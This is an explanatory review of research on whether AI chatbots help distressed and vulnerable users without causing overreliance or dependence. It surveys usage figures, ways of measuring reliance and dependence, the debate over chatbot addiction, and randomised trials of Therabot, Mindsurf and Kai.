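# Can AI advice support vulnerable users without overreliance? The evidence so far

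## Who asks AI for advice in distress, and what has to be true for it to help safely

People who feel anxious, low or overwhelmed increasingly ask AI systems for advice. Mostly they use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which were not built for mental health care. Some use purpose-built chatbots, which companies and universities design and test for mental health support. Other services use AI only to pick suggestions from material that people have written. It is still unclear whether these systems help people in distress, and whether they can do so without those people trusting the advice more than they should.

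Chatbots appeal to people in distress because they are available at night and usually free. Natalia Amat Lefort and colleagues at Leiden University (2026) surveyed 4,600 people in several European countries about emotional support from AI. Most of those who used it wanted to cope with stress and anxiety, and relationship trouble was also a common reason. Human help is harder to get. Only about half of people in England with a common mental health problem receive treatment, mostly medication rather than therapy, according to Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026). In a UK poll for the charity Mental Health UK, 24% of people who had used chatbots for support gave long waits for services as a reason (Healthcare Management, *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*).

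### How many people ask

Hadar Shoval and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, found that 29.3% of 584 adult AI users had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice. The share was 47.0% among users in severe distress, as measured by the DASS-21, a standard 21-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress.

The researchers ran the survey in November 2025 through an online panel of Israelis aged 18 to 70 who had all used ChatGPT, Gemini or something similar in the past year, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026). Respondents counted as a "yes" if they had asked an AI system at least once for emotional support, advice on coping with difficulties or help with a mental health matter, so a single question counted the same as daily use. The researchers did not measure whether the conversations helped. With 584 respondents, the 29.3% figure has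 a margin of error of almost four points in either direction, and the figure for severe distress is less certain because it comes from a smaller group.

Distress was the main predictor of whether people asked a chatbot for advice. People with an anxious attachment style, who worry about being abandoned or unloved, also asked more often, but most of that link disappeared once the researchers controlled for distress. People who avoid closeness asked less, even when they were struggling. So people who bring their troubles to a chatbot are, on average, more distressed than AI users overall.

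Other estimates vary widely. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found published figures from 3% to 70% of AI users. Its pooled estimate was about 27%, close to the Israeli one, but the surveys it combined differ so much that the agreement offers only limited reassurance.

Estimates vary partly because they use different denominators. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 16% of American adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. That figure counts all adults, including those who don't use AI at all. If half of adults used AI, the same 16% would be 32% of users.

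The wording of the question matters at least as much. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain et al., 2025) asked Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought "advice or help" from AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% said they had. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu et al., 2026) found a rate of only 2.7% among students in England, but its questionnaire was about access to mental health support and listed chatbots as one option alongside websites and clinical services. Many other surveys ask about AI use and offer mental health as one purpose among several. A student who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might well tick the box in that kind of survey but not in the English one. The English sample also came mainly from schools in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and nearly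 8,000 students stopped before they reached the question, as *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) noted.

Polls that verified respondents' identity also reported lower figures. In Bodner and colleagues' review, the five that did so averaged 19%, compared with 35.8% for the fourteen that did not or did not say whether they had. The review cites research suggesting that bots may produce 30% to 50% of the responses in some online surveys.

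Company records give lower figures than surveys because they count conversations, not people. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations, and Anthropic's count of roughly 6% for personal guidance on Claude. These figures are compatible with the surveys if most people ask rarely. In the paper's own Belgian survey, 68.5% of the 73 students who had used chatbots for their mental health did so rarely, and none did so daily. Taken together, the evidence suggests that between a fifth and a third of adult AI users have asked for such advice at least once, that regular use is much rarer, and that the rate rises with distress.

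### What makes a user vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone whose distress, illness, age or isolation makes bad advice more likely to harm them or harder for them to recognise. These users face very different risks, so a safeguard that protects one may do nothing for another.

Young people are vulnerable mostly because they are inexperienced. A thirteen-year-old has less knowledge to check a confident answer against and may not be able to arrange other help without a parent. Young people are also the heaviest users. Mental Health Research Canada's *Who's Using AI for Mental Health Support in Canada?* puts use among young adults at nearly six times the rate among older adults. Older adults may face risks of their own, but Bodner and colleagues found a notable lack of data on them.

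Someone in an acute suicidal, psychotic or manic crisis may act within hours, leaving little time to correct bad advice, and may be unable to doubt a reply that confirms a false belief. *Is AI making your crisis worse?* (Ynetnews) described a study of 810 conversations with nine models in which the most concerning replies came in cases of psychosis and mania. Problems could also build up over a conversation, so a reply that looked reasonable alone could be part of a harmful sequence.

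Good advice for one chronic illness can be dangerous for someone with another. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 19 case descriptions. The models readily recommended lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, for binge-eating disorder, and rated it inappropriate for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, where it carries significant risks. Those ratings are sound when the condition is known, but a person who types only that they can't stop eating could have more than one of these conditions, and may not know which.

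An isolated person may have only the chatbot's answer to go on, with no partner or friend who might say that an idea is terrible before the person acts on it. If things go wrong, nobody close by will see it.

These states overlap, and people move in and out of them. An adult who usually judges advice well may judge it poorly after a week without sleep. Results for the average user also may not apply to people in these states. *The Relational Amplifier*, a preprint on 584 adults, found that seeing the AI as human-like was associated with less anxiety about the AI relationship among people in low distress, but more among people in high distress. Averaging the two groups would have hidden this difference.

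### Two ways to produce a suggestion

A large language model is a statistical program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next word fragment and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the errors. They then refine it on example conversations and ratings of its answers, which gives it much of its helpful and sympathetic manner. When a user sends a message, the model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Consumer products add standing instructions from the company, safety layers, memory and often web search.

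AI-generated advice consists of suggestions that a language model writes when the user asks. It can respond to any detail the user mentions. Two people who type the same words may get different replies, and normally no one has read the reply before the user does.

In AI-curated advice, people write or approve the suggestions beforehand, and an AI system selects, orders or lightly edits what a user sees. One common method converts the user's message and every stored suggestion into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then shows the suggestions closest in meaning to the message. As long as the editing stays light, such a system cannot invent a remedy, but it can still choose an unsuitable suggestion, and it cannot help with problems the collection doesn't cover.

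General-purpose and purpose-built chatbots differ in what their makers designed and tested them for. A purpose-built chatbot may compose its replies or use prepared ones. Early versions of Woebot and Wysa, two well-known mental health chatbots, relied mainly on decision trees and rules. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, generates its replies with a language model trained on the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and action.

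Suppose someone writes: "I can't sleep and I dread work." The following replies are illustrations, but typical ones.

- A general-purpose chatbot sympathises, gives some tips on sleep, asks what is wrong at work and perhaps offers to draft an email to the manager. It may add that a doctor can help if the problem lasts.
- A purpose-built chatbot that composes its replies stays closer to a method. It asks how long the person lies awake and what goes through their mind, then leads them through an exercise on one of those thoughts.
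- A purpose-built chatbot with a script asks for a mood rating from 1 to 10 and, depending on the number, opens a prepared lesson on sleep.
- A curated service shows a few short suggestions from its collection, say one about getting out of bed after twenty wakeful minutes and one from a person who asked their boss for a lighter week. Neither mentions the user's own job.

Flathers and colleagues included a case much like this, of everyday stress with no underlying disorder. When asked an open-ended question about what they would recommend, the models named an average of only 1.6 specific treatments or resources, compared with 11.8 across all the cases, which is reassuring. But when the question was whether any apps would help, 84% of replies recommended the meditation app Headspace. The researchers queried the models directly, without the layers that consumer products add, so users may see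 different answers.

Most people who turn to chatbots for support use general-purpose ones. In the Mental Health UK poll, 66% of those who had used chatbots for support named general-purpose products and 29% named platforms specific to mental health. Of the Belgian students in Bernaerts and colleagues' survey, 96% used ChatGPT. Yet Bernaerts and colleagues point out that most studies have examined whether mental health chatbots can help. Evidence about a product that clinicians designed and tested doesn't necessarily apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

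### How researchers test whether it helps

Surveys cannot establish whether AI advice improves anyone's mental health. *Frequent Generative AI Use Linked to Increased Depressive Symptoms*, from HMP Global Learning Network, describes a survey of over 20,000 US adults in which daily AI users had modestly higher depression scores than non-users. Heavy use may lower mood, but Hadar Shoval and colleagues' results suggest that the same pattern would appear if low mood leads people to use AI.

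A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who receives the chatbot. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is evidence of an effect. How to interpret that difference depends on what the other group gets. People in a waitlist control receive nothing until the study is over, while those in an active control receive something else, such as another treatment or a neutral app. A trial of the chatbot Kai among Hebrew-speaking students, listed in the ISRCTN trial registry, has both kinds of control. One group uses Kai, another attends twelve weekly therapy sessions with a psychologist, and a third waits. A waitlist is easier to beat than an active control because attention and the expectation of getting better can improve people's scores whatever the treatment contains.

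Many of the scores come from two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, each rated from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety over the same period and on the same scale, for a total of up to 21. On both, clinicians commonly read a total of 10 or more as at least moderate symptoms.

To compare trials that use different scales, researchers convert the gap between groups into an effect size, usually the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

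d = (control mean − treated mean) / standard deviation

If the control group ends at 12 on the PHQ-9, the chatbot group ends at 9.5, and the standard deviation is 5, the effect size (d) is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group is doing better than about 69% of the control group. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### The argument for safe support

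Safe support requires more than a good trial result. The full case rests on five premises. If all five hold for a particular system and group of users, the system helps those users without leading them to rely on it too much.

1. **The advice is good enough to help.** The person who can't sleep and dreads work ends up better off than they would have been without it. The comparison is with whatever they would otherwise have had, which might be a therapist, a friend, a web search or nothing.
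2. **People act on it to the degree it deserves.** They follow the good suggestions and drop the bad ones. Ignoring sound advice counts as a failure here, and so does obeying a mistake.
3. **Use does not weaken their judgement or crowd out other help.** After six months the person can still think through a bad week alone, and still rings their sister or their doctor.
4. **The advice fits the person.** A sleep tip that suits an overworked accountant may be wrong for someone with bipolar disorder, in whom sleeping less can be an early sign of mania.
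5. **Someone notices when it fails.** A clinician, a moderator or a member of the company's staff learns that the advice was wrong, or that the user is getting worse, early enough to do something about it.

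## When reliance becomes overreliance or dependence

Overreliance and dependence are different problems, though people tend to call both overreliance. Someone who stops taking their medication because a chatbot suggested it has relied on that advice too much, even if they had never used a chatbot before. Someone who can't sleep without talking to a chatbot may be dependent on it, even if all its advice has been good. Better judgement would have protected the person who stopped the medication, but it would do little for the person who can't sleep.

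### Relying on a piece of advice

Reliance means acting on advice or letting it change a decision. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a tired person may rely on advice they only half believe because checking it is too much work. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows good advice and disregards bad advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model more than its abilities warrant, either by accepting wrong output or by handing over a decision that the person shouldn't delegate. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, such as dismissing a chatbot's sound suggestion to see a doctor because it got something else wrong last week.

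Most experiments on advice have the same structure: a participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight on advice, which most papers call the weight of advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used it to compare advice from AI with advice from people:

weight on advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

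Suppose a person with burnout plans to take 2 days off, a chatbot recommends 10, and the person takes 6. The weight on advice is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5, meaning the person moved halfway towards the recommendation. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the person's original plan already matches the advice, because the denominator is zero. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, participants moved an average of 38% of the way towards an enterprise AI system's recommendation, and their forecasts became more accurate on average. Moving that far would have been a mistake if the recommendations had been bad.

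Many decisions, such as whether to call in sick, are choices rather than numbers. For these, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person changed their answer to match the AI. It also used the agreement fraction, which counts every match, including cases where the person already had the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes in its review of such measures that neither shows whether people were right to follow the AI. To find that out, researchers have to score good and bad advice separately. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes the usual approach of measuring the share of correct advice that people follow and the share of incorrect advice that they ignore. The overreliance rate is the share of incorrect advice that people follow.

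### A worked example with 100 suggestions

In a hypothetical example, four people each receive the same 100 suggestions from a chatbot, 90 sound and 10 unsound. A right decision means following a sound suggestion or ignoring an unsound one.

| User | Sound advice followed (of 90) | Unsound advice followed (of 10) | Following rate | Overreliance rate | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
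| Amir follows everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Beth follows nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Carla discriminates well | 81 | 1 | 82% | 10% | 90 |
| Dan discriminates badly | 72 | 10 | 82% | 100% | 72 |

Carla and Dan both followed 82% of the advice, but Carla avoided nine of the ten unsound suggestions and Dan avoided none. A study that reported only how much advice users followed would not show this difference. Beth's overreliance rate is zero, but she achieved that by missing out on 90 suggestions that would have helped her.

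Accuracy is also a flawed measure, because it treats following bad advice and passing up good advice as equal mistakes. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, it is the most widely used measure, and by that measure Amir and Carla tie at 90 right decisions. But Amir follows bad advice in all ten of his mistakes, while Carla passes up good advice in nine of hers and follows bad advice in one. If missing a sound suggestion lowers wellbeing by 1 point and following an unsound one lowers it by 20, Amir loses 200 points and Carla loses 29. Beth, who ignores the chatbot, loses 90. She comes out ahead of Amir whenever an unsound suggestion does more than nine times as much harm as a sound one does good. For an accountant who sleeps badly, a poor tip probably means one more bad night. For someone with bipolar disorder, a suggestion to stop medication could easily pass that threshold, so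 the same habit of following the same chatbot can be fine for one user and dangerous for another.

The overreliance rate also does not show whether the advice caused the mistake. If Amir had already decided to stop his medication, the chatbot only failed to talk him out of it. *Knowing About Knowing* therefore also measured how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. According to *Explain To Decide*, the difference between persuading someone into an error and failing to prevent one is ethically vital.

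This is hard to measure with real advice to people in distress, partly because unsound suggestions may be rare. If a user followed 3 of 10 unsound suggestions, the estimated rate would be 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Researchers who use quiz questions can plant wrong answers to get more cases, but they can hardly give harmful advice on purpose to someone who is struggling. Invented cases would avoid the ethical problem, but a calm participant judging someone else's situation may be more critical than the same person would be when distressed. Trials of personal advice therefore tend to report only a following rate, meaning the share of people who acted on the advice, as a large UK trial did.

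### Why personal advice is harder to score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should I tell my mother I'm depressed?" The chatbot gives arguments on both sides and leans towards telling her. The user decides not to, but for a reason the chatbot gave. It's unclear whether the user relied on the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard measures of reliance fail in such cases, because a conversation has no single moment of decision and people accept parts of a reply while rejecting others. Often nobody can say what the correct answer was.

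One proposal defines overreliance and underreliance by outcomes. A person overrelies if they use the model and don't get the outcome they wanted, and underrelies if they don't use it and miss an outcome they could have got only by using it. For personal advice, researchers would have to wait days or weeks to measure the outcome.

This proposal makes open-ended advice measurable, but it has problems. Luck affects outcomes. A sound suggestion to ring a friend can go badly because the friend is in a foul mood, and a person who stops antidepressants may feel fine for weeks. Underreliance depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes for an individual. The outcome a person wants can also be part of the illness. Someone with anorexia who asks for help losing weight, and loses it, has achieved their goal. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest checking whether the user's wellbeing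 suffered, which would catch this case. Having clinicians rate the advice based on what the user had disclosed at the time, and separately tracking how the user fares, would probably be better still.

Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence of harm from overreliance on language models is limited, and attribute this partly to a lack of valid measures. Their explanation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that overreliance is common. The rate among people in distress will remain unknown until someone measures it properly.

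### Coming to need the chatbot

Overreliance can happen in a single exchange. The other problems develop over weeks or months:

- **Emotional dependence** is needing the chatbot to cope with feelings, with distress when it is unavailable.
- **Problematic use** involves losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite real harm.
- **Displacement** is use that takes the place of contact with friends, family or professionals.
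- **Loss of skill** means getting worse at something because the chatbot now does it, such as thinking through a decision or calming down after an argument.

A person can have one of these problems without the others. A student who chats with a chatbot until 4 a.m. and fails an exam has trouble controlling their use, but might feel fine during a week without internet. A widower who calls his daughter less since he started using a chatbot has replaced some human contact, even if he never follows its advice.

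Loss of skill could lead to more overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues compare language models with calculators. People who use calculators get slower at mental arithmetic, but this does little harm because calculators are almost always right and the skill is narrow. Language models make more mistakes, and spotting those mistakes takes the judgement that people stop practising when they rely on the models.

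So far the evidence on skills comes mostly from education. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and concluded that the evidence pointed towards weaker skills among people who relied on AI heavily, and worse performance when it was unavailable. But two studies of the effect on actual skills had contrasting results. The skills included problem-solving, critical thinking and research. Heavy reliance could plausibly also weaken people's ability to get through a bad evening alone, but findings from education are poor evidence for that.

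### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers mostly study these problems with questionnaires, which often don't match the problem. Nearly all the studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review were surveys, most measured people only once, and 20 of the 37 sampled college or university students. They are therefore weak evidence about people who are ill or isolated.

Problematic use has the most questionnaires. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, is based on the American psychiatric manual's criteria for internet gaming disorder. Its developers validated it, and one other study in the review used it. Other researchers adapted questionnaires on addiction to social media, smartphones or computers, and one study took seven questions from a scale for fast food addiction. Dagnino and colleagues object that researchers who use such scales assume heavy AI use works like gambling or gaming,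 when they should be testing whether it does.

The match is worse for emotional dependence. Six studies in the review set out to examine it, but only one used questions that mainly measured it. Four used questions about addictive or compulsive behaviour, and the questions in the other study fitted no single category. Some scales also combine different problems in one score. One asked people whether "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and whether they found it difficult to stop using it, so a user who is fond of ChatGPT could get the same total as one who struggles to stop. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* raises a similar concern, that some scales may not distinguish needing a chatbot emotionally from needing it to get things done.

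Questionnaires are particularly bad at detecting overreliance. They can measure how much someone trusts a chatbot, but people can't reliably report their own overreliance, because they usually wouldn't have followed a suggestion if they had realised it was wrong. Of the seven studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review that aimed to examine overreliance, two used questions that clearly matched the concept. A scale for dependence on language models has a part called "functional dependence", but the reviewers found that it largely measures trust in the model's output.

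At least one questionnaire, the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, includes questions about displacement. Its developers, Kasturiratna and Hartanto, tested it in five studies with 1,259 people. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial on bonds with AI, describes one part of the scale as covering social substitution, meaning interaction with AI in place of human contact. The other parts cover emotional closeness and moral regard for the AI, so a high total needn't mean displacement. Even the substitution questions rely on people's own view of what they would have done without the chatbot. A more convincing study would count people's contacts with others before and after they start using a chatbot, and compare the change with that in a similar group who don't use one.

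Researchers often include displacement in a broader score. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China who used AI companions or chatbots. Their measure of dependence had six indicators, including impaired control, distress, reliance on the AI to manage emotions, and displacement of offline communication. Such a score may help identify people who are struggling, but it can't show which kind of help they need. A four-week chatbot trial avoided this problem by measuring emotional dependence and problematic use separately.

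Neuroscience News' *How Humans Emotionally Bond With AI* describes another scale, which researchers in Japan developed to measure whether people seek emotional reassurance from AI or prefer to keep their distance. Seeking reassurance does not necessarily indicate dependence, since someone can want it without needing it.

Validation usually means that researchers checked whether answers to related questions go together. That check is useful, but it doesn't show that high scorers would struggle without the chatbot. A direct test would be to take the chatbot away for a week and see who has trouble coping. The wider evidence is weak too. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated how much weight to give the findings of 22 empirical studies, and gave 16 a lower rating and six a moderate one. Yan selected and rated the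 studies alone, so other reviewers might have rated some differently, but the overall result agrees with Dagnino and colleagues' review.

### Four hard cases

A man with depression might talk to a chatbot every night while his PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 9. The nightly habit alone doesn't make him dependent. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. He is emotionally dependent if he panics when the app is down, but not if he reads a book and goes to bed. Even if he is dependent, a trial that measured only his depression score would record a success because his depression has improved.

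A woman follows a chatbot's good advice to get out of bed when she can't sleep, without knowing why it should work. This doesn't raise her overreliance rate, which measures how often she follows wrong advice. Patients do much the same when they take a prescribed tablet, but they have some reason to trust a doctor, who has training, a licence and their medical history. Whether the woman relies too much on the chatbot depends on how she would respond to bad advice, which nobody knows until she gets some. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people check what they are told, since heavy reliance with little checking can be a warning sign even when every answer so far was right. She can reasonably skip the check for a harmless sleep tip, but not for a change of medication.

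A chatbot can't displace other help if the user has no therapist, friend or relative to turn to. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, because they couldn't get professional help or because they feared burdening others. A chatbot could still displace help for people who feared being a burden, since they may have a friend who would gladly have answered. A lack of professional help may also be temporary. Someone who starts using a chatbot while on a waiting list might turn down the therapist when a place comes up, and a survey taken during the wait would miss this. The 16 mental health experts interviewed for the paper considered human connection essential in a crisis, and the paper recommends that chatbots act as a bridge to it.

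Suppose a woman with severe anxiety uses a chatbot before every shift and has kept her job for a year because of it. Without it, she would be distressed and might stop working. She is emotionally dependent on it by definition, but that isn't obviously bad. People with diabetes need insulin, and nobody thinks they would be better off without it. Meeting the definition of dependence doesn't show whether the dependence is harmful, so researchers have to measure harm separately.

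The comparison with medication has limits. A prescriber reviews whether a drug still works and can reduce the dose gradually. Usually no one does this for a chatbot, and the company can change it overnight. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports that users of Replika, a companion app, described grief, anger and distress after it removed its erotic role-play feature. The woman with anxiety faces a similar risk even if the chatbot has only helped her. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* accepts that a meaningful bond with an AI can support a person's life, but sees a problem when the person repeatedly struggles to adapt to changes in that bond, with significant consequences.

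### Whether to call it addiction

Some researchers go further and describe heavy chatbot use as an addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review of the evidence by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They found 12 original studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The studies showed that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

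Attachment and addiction both have demanding definitions. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world and suffers when separated from it. Confiding in a chatbot after a bad day shows only one of these. Addiction requires signs such as loss of control and continued use despite harm, not just frequent use or comfort. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app, but neither figure measures control over use.

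The review covers work from 2010 to 2025, so it provides little evidence about the newest chatbots, and it includes physical robots and scripted chatbots as well as apps built on language models. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. The researchers lost the records of their original search and had to check every source again, and they don't present the set as exhaustive. A review like this can show that the case for addiction is unproven without ruling out that some users are addicted.

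Other researchers think the comparison with addiction is already useful. Karen Shen of the University of British Columbia (UBC) and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Users described symptoms that match criteria for behavioural addiction. Chatbots dominated some people's thoughts at the expense of other activities, and some had tried to quit but failed. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) attributes part of the problem to design, because a chatbot can grant almost any request instantly and with little effort. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue from early clinical observations that an addiction framework could help explain how intensive use destabilises some vulnerable people, including rare cases with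 psychotic symptoms.

This evidence is not enough to support a diagnosis. People who post about being unable to quit are an unusual group, so the Reddit study shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Treuer and Incze's article is a viewpoint that proposes a mechanism without testing it. The distress over Replika resembles both withdrawal and ordinary grief at losing something one loved. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* makes the comparison with withdrawal but states that the pattern may not be clinically diagnosable.

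The main disagreement is over how much we can conclude from symptoms that resemble those of addiction. A keen runner also thinks about running all day and feels awful after a week off, but few people would call that a disorder unless it was damaging the runner's life. Studies of chatbot users would need to show similar damage, and that it was caused by the chatbot rather than by the depression or loneliness that led people to use it. On current evidence, it is too early to diagnose chatbot addiction. But a student who has tried three times to stop using a chatbot and is still awake with it at 4 a.m. needs help now, and a clinician can ask about sleep, failed attempts to cut down and time with friends without deciding what to call the problem.

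## Whether chatbots reduce distress in clinical trials

Clinical trials have mostly measured support by whether scores on a depression or anxiety questionnaire fall after a few weeks. By that measure, people who get a purpose-built chatbot do somewhat better on average than people who get nothing. There is much less evidence that they do better than people who get another cheap form of help, such as a workbook or ordinary ChatGPT. Researchers have rarely checked whether participants became dependent on the chatbot or turned away from other help.

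### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), tested Dartmouth's chatbot, Therabot. It recruited 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The trial randomly assigned them to use Therabot straight away or join a waitlist. Therabot users received daily prompts to talk to the chatbot for four weeks, then could continue without prompts for another four. In all three groups, symptoms fell further among Therabot users than among those on the waitlist, at both four and eight weeks.

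Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages measure how much Therabot users changed from the start of the trial to the end, so they aren't comparable with the effect sizes from other trials. They could also overstate Therabot's effect, because people on the waitlist may have improved too. According to *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, participants in the eating disorder group were at elevated risk but did not have an established eating disorder.

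On average, participants spent a little over six hours with Therabot and sent 260 messages, though the number of messages ranged from 1 to 1,557, according to The Mental Elf, a site that appraises mental health research. They rated their working alliance with the chatbot, meaning the bond and the agreement on goals, about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy rate theirs.

Staff monitored Therabot throughout the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The results may therefore not hold for Therabot without staff monitoring. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warn that generative chatbots can become dangerous to users in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

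### Two larger trials from 2026

By far the largest of these trials took place in Mexico. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, studied 1,964 women aged 18 to 50 with mild to severe distress. Half got free access to Mindsurf, a commercial app based on cognitive behavioural therapy, for three or six months. The other half waited six months for access.

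Across surveys at one, two and six months, women with access to the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better on a combined index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Their depression scores were about 1.5 points lower on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Half of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those on the waiting list, or roughly one fewer case for every eight women offered the app. Drop-out was low for a trial of this kind, with 82% of participants answering the final survey.

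Mindsurf also includes a mood diary, recorded exercises and self-assessments, so the AI's advice may account for only part of the gain. The researchers looked for harm and found that severe depression and severe anxiety were less common among women with access to the app. That is reassuring about the average user, but an app could help many people, harm a few and still lower the total number of severe cases. The PHQ-8 also doesn't measure suicidal thoughts, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations, which might have shown whether any of the advice was bad.

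The second trial tested Kai, the chatbot for Hebrew-speaking students. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 distressed students in Israel to Kai, weekly group therapy or a waitlist for 12 weeks (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*). At the end, Kai users had improved 2.08 points more than the waitlist on the GAD-7 anxiety scale and 1.91 points more on the PHQ-9 depression scale. Dividing these differences by the spread of starting scores gives effect sizes of roughly 0.4.

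Less than half of that anxiety gap came from Kai users getting better. Their average score fell by less than a point on a 21-point scale, from 7.22 to 6.31, while the waitlist group's rose from 7.50 to 8.66. Kai may have protected students from whatever made the waitlist group more anxious, which would be a real benefit, but a different one from reducing anxiety they already had.

The gaps were about as large three months later, though only 64% of the students were still taking part. One result weakened. Among students who started with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, 46.5% of Kai users scored below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 14.1% on the waitlist. At follow-up the figures were 50.9% and 37.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a paper in another journal about a trial with the same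 three groups and the same length. It appears to be the same trial, and if so, the two papers aren't independent confirmation.

### Why a waitlist makes a chatbot look better

People tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later even without treatment. A study with no comparison group can't separate this improvement from the effect of the chatbot. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such a study of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, following 305 adults who used it between May and September 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for the company. The study can show that people were willing to use Ash, but any improvement in their symptoms might have happened anyway.

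A waitlist solves that problem, because natural recovery should be about the same in both groups. But attention and expectation still favour the chatbot group. Since its members fill in the questionnaires themselves, they may also report what they think the researchers are hoping for. People on the waitlist may be disappointed, or may put off finding other help because some is on its way. All of this widens the gap between the groups:

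gap against a waitlist = effect of the chatbot's content + effect of attention and expectation + effect of being made to wait

An active control that gets as much attention and raises the same hopes removes the last two terms:

gap against an active control = effect of the chatbot's content − effect of the alternative's content

Suppose a chatbot's content lowers PHQ-9 scores by 1 point, attention and expectation lower them by another point, and waiting raises them by half a point. The gap between groups would be 2.5 points in a trial against a waitlist and 1 point in a trial against an app with no useful content. Against a workbook whose content also lowers scores by 1 point, the gap would be zero, even though both help. A null result against an active control therefore means that the chatbot was no better than the alternative, which might also be good.

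Angelucci and colleagues checked whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They told a random subset of participants the main hypothesis, and this did not make the effect larger. They also found that women with the app slept about ten minutes longer a night, which they calculated from bedtimes and waking times. People are less likely to distort such answers to please a researcher. These checks make it unlikely that participants were simply being polite, but they don't rule out that expecting to feel better made some women feel better.

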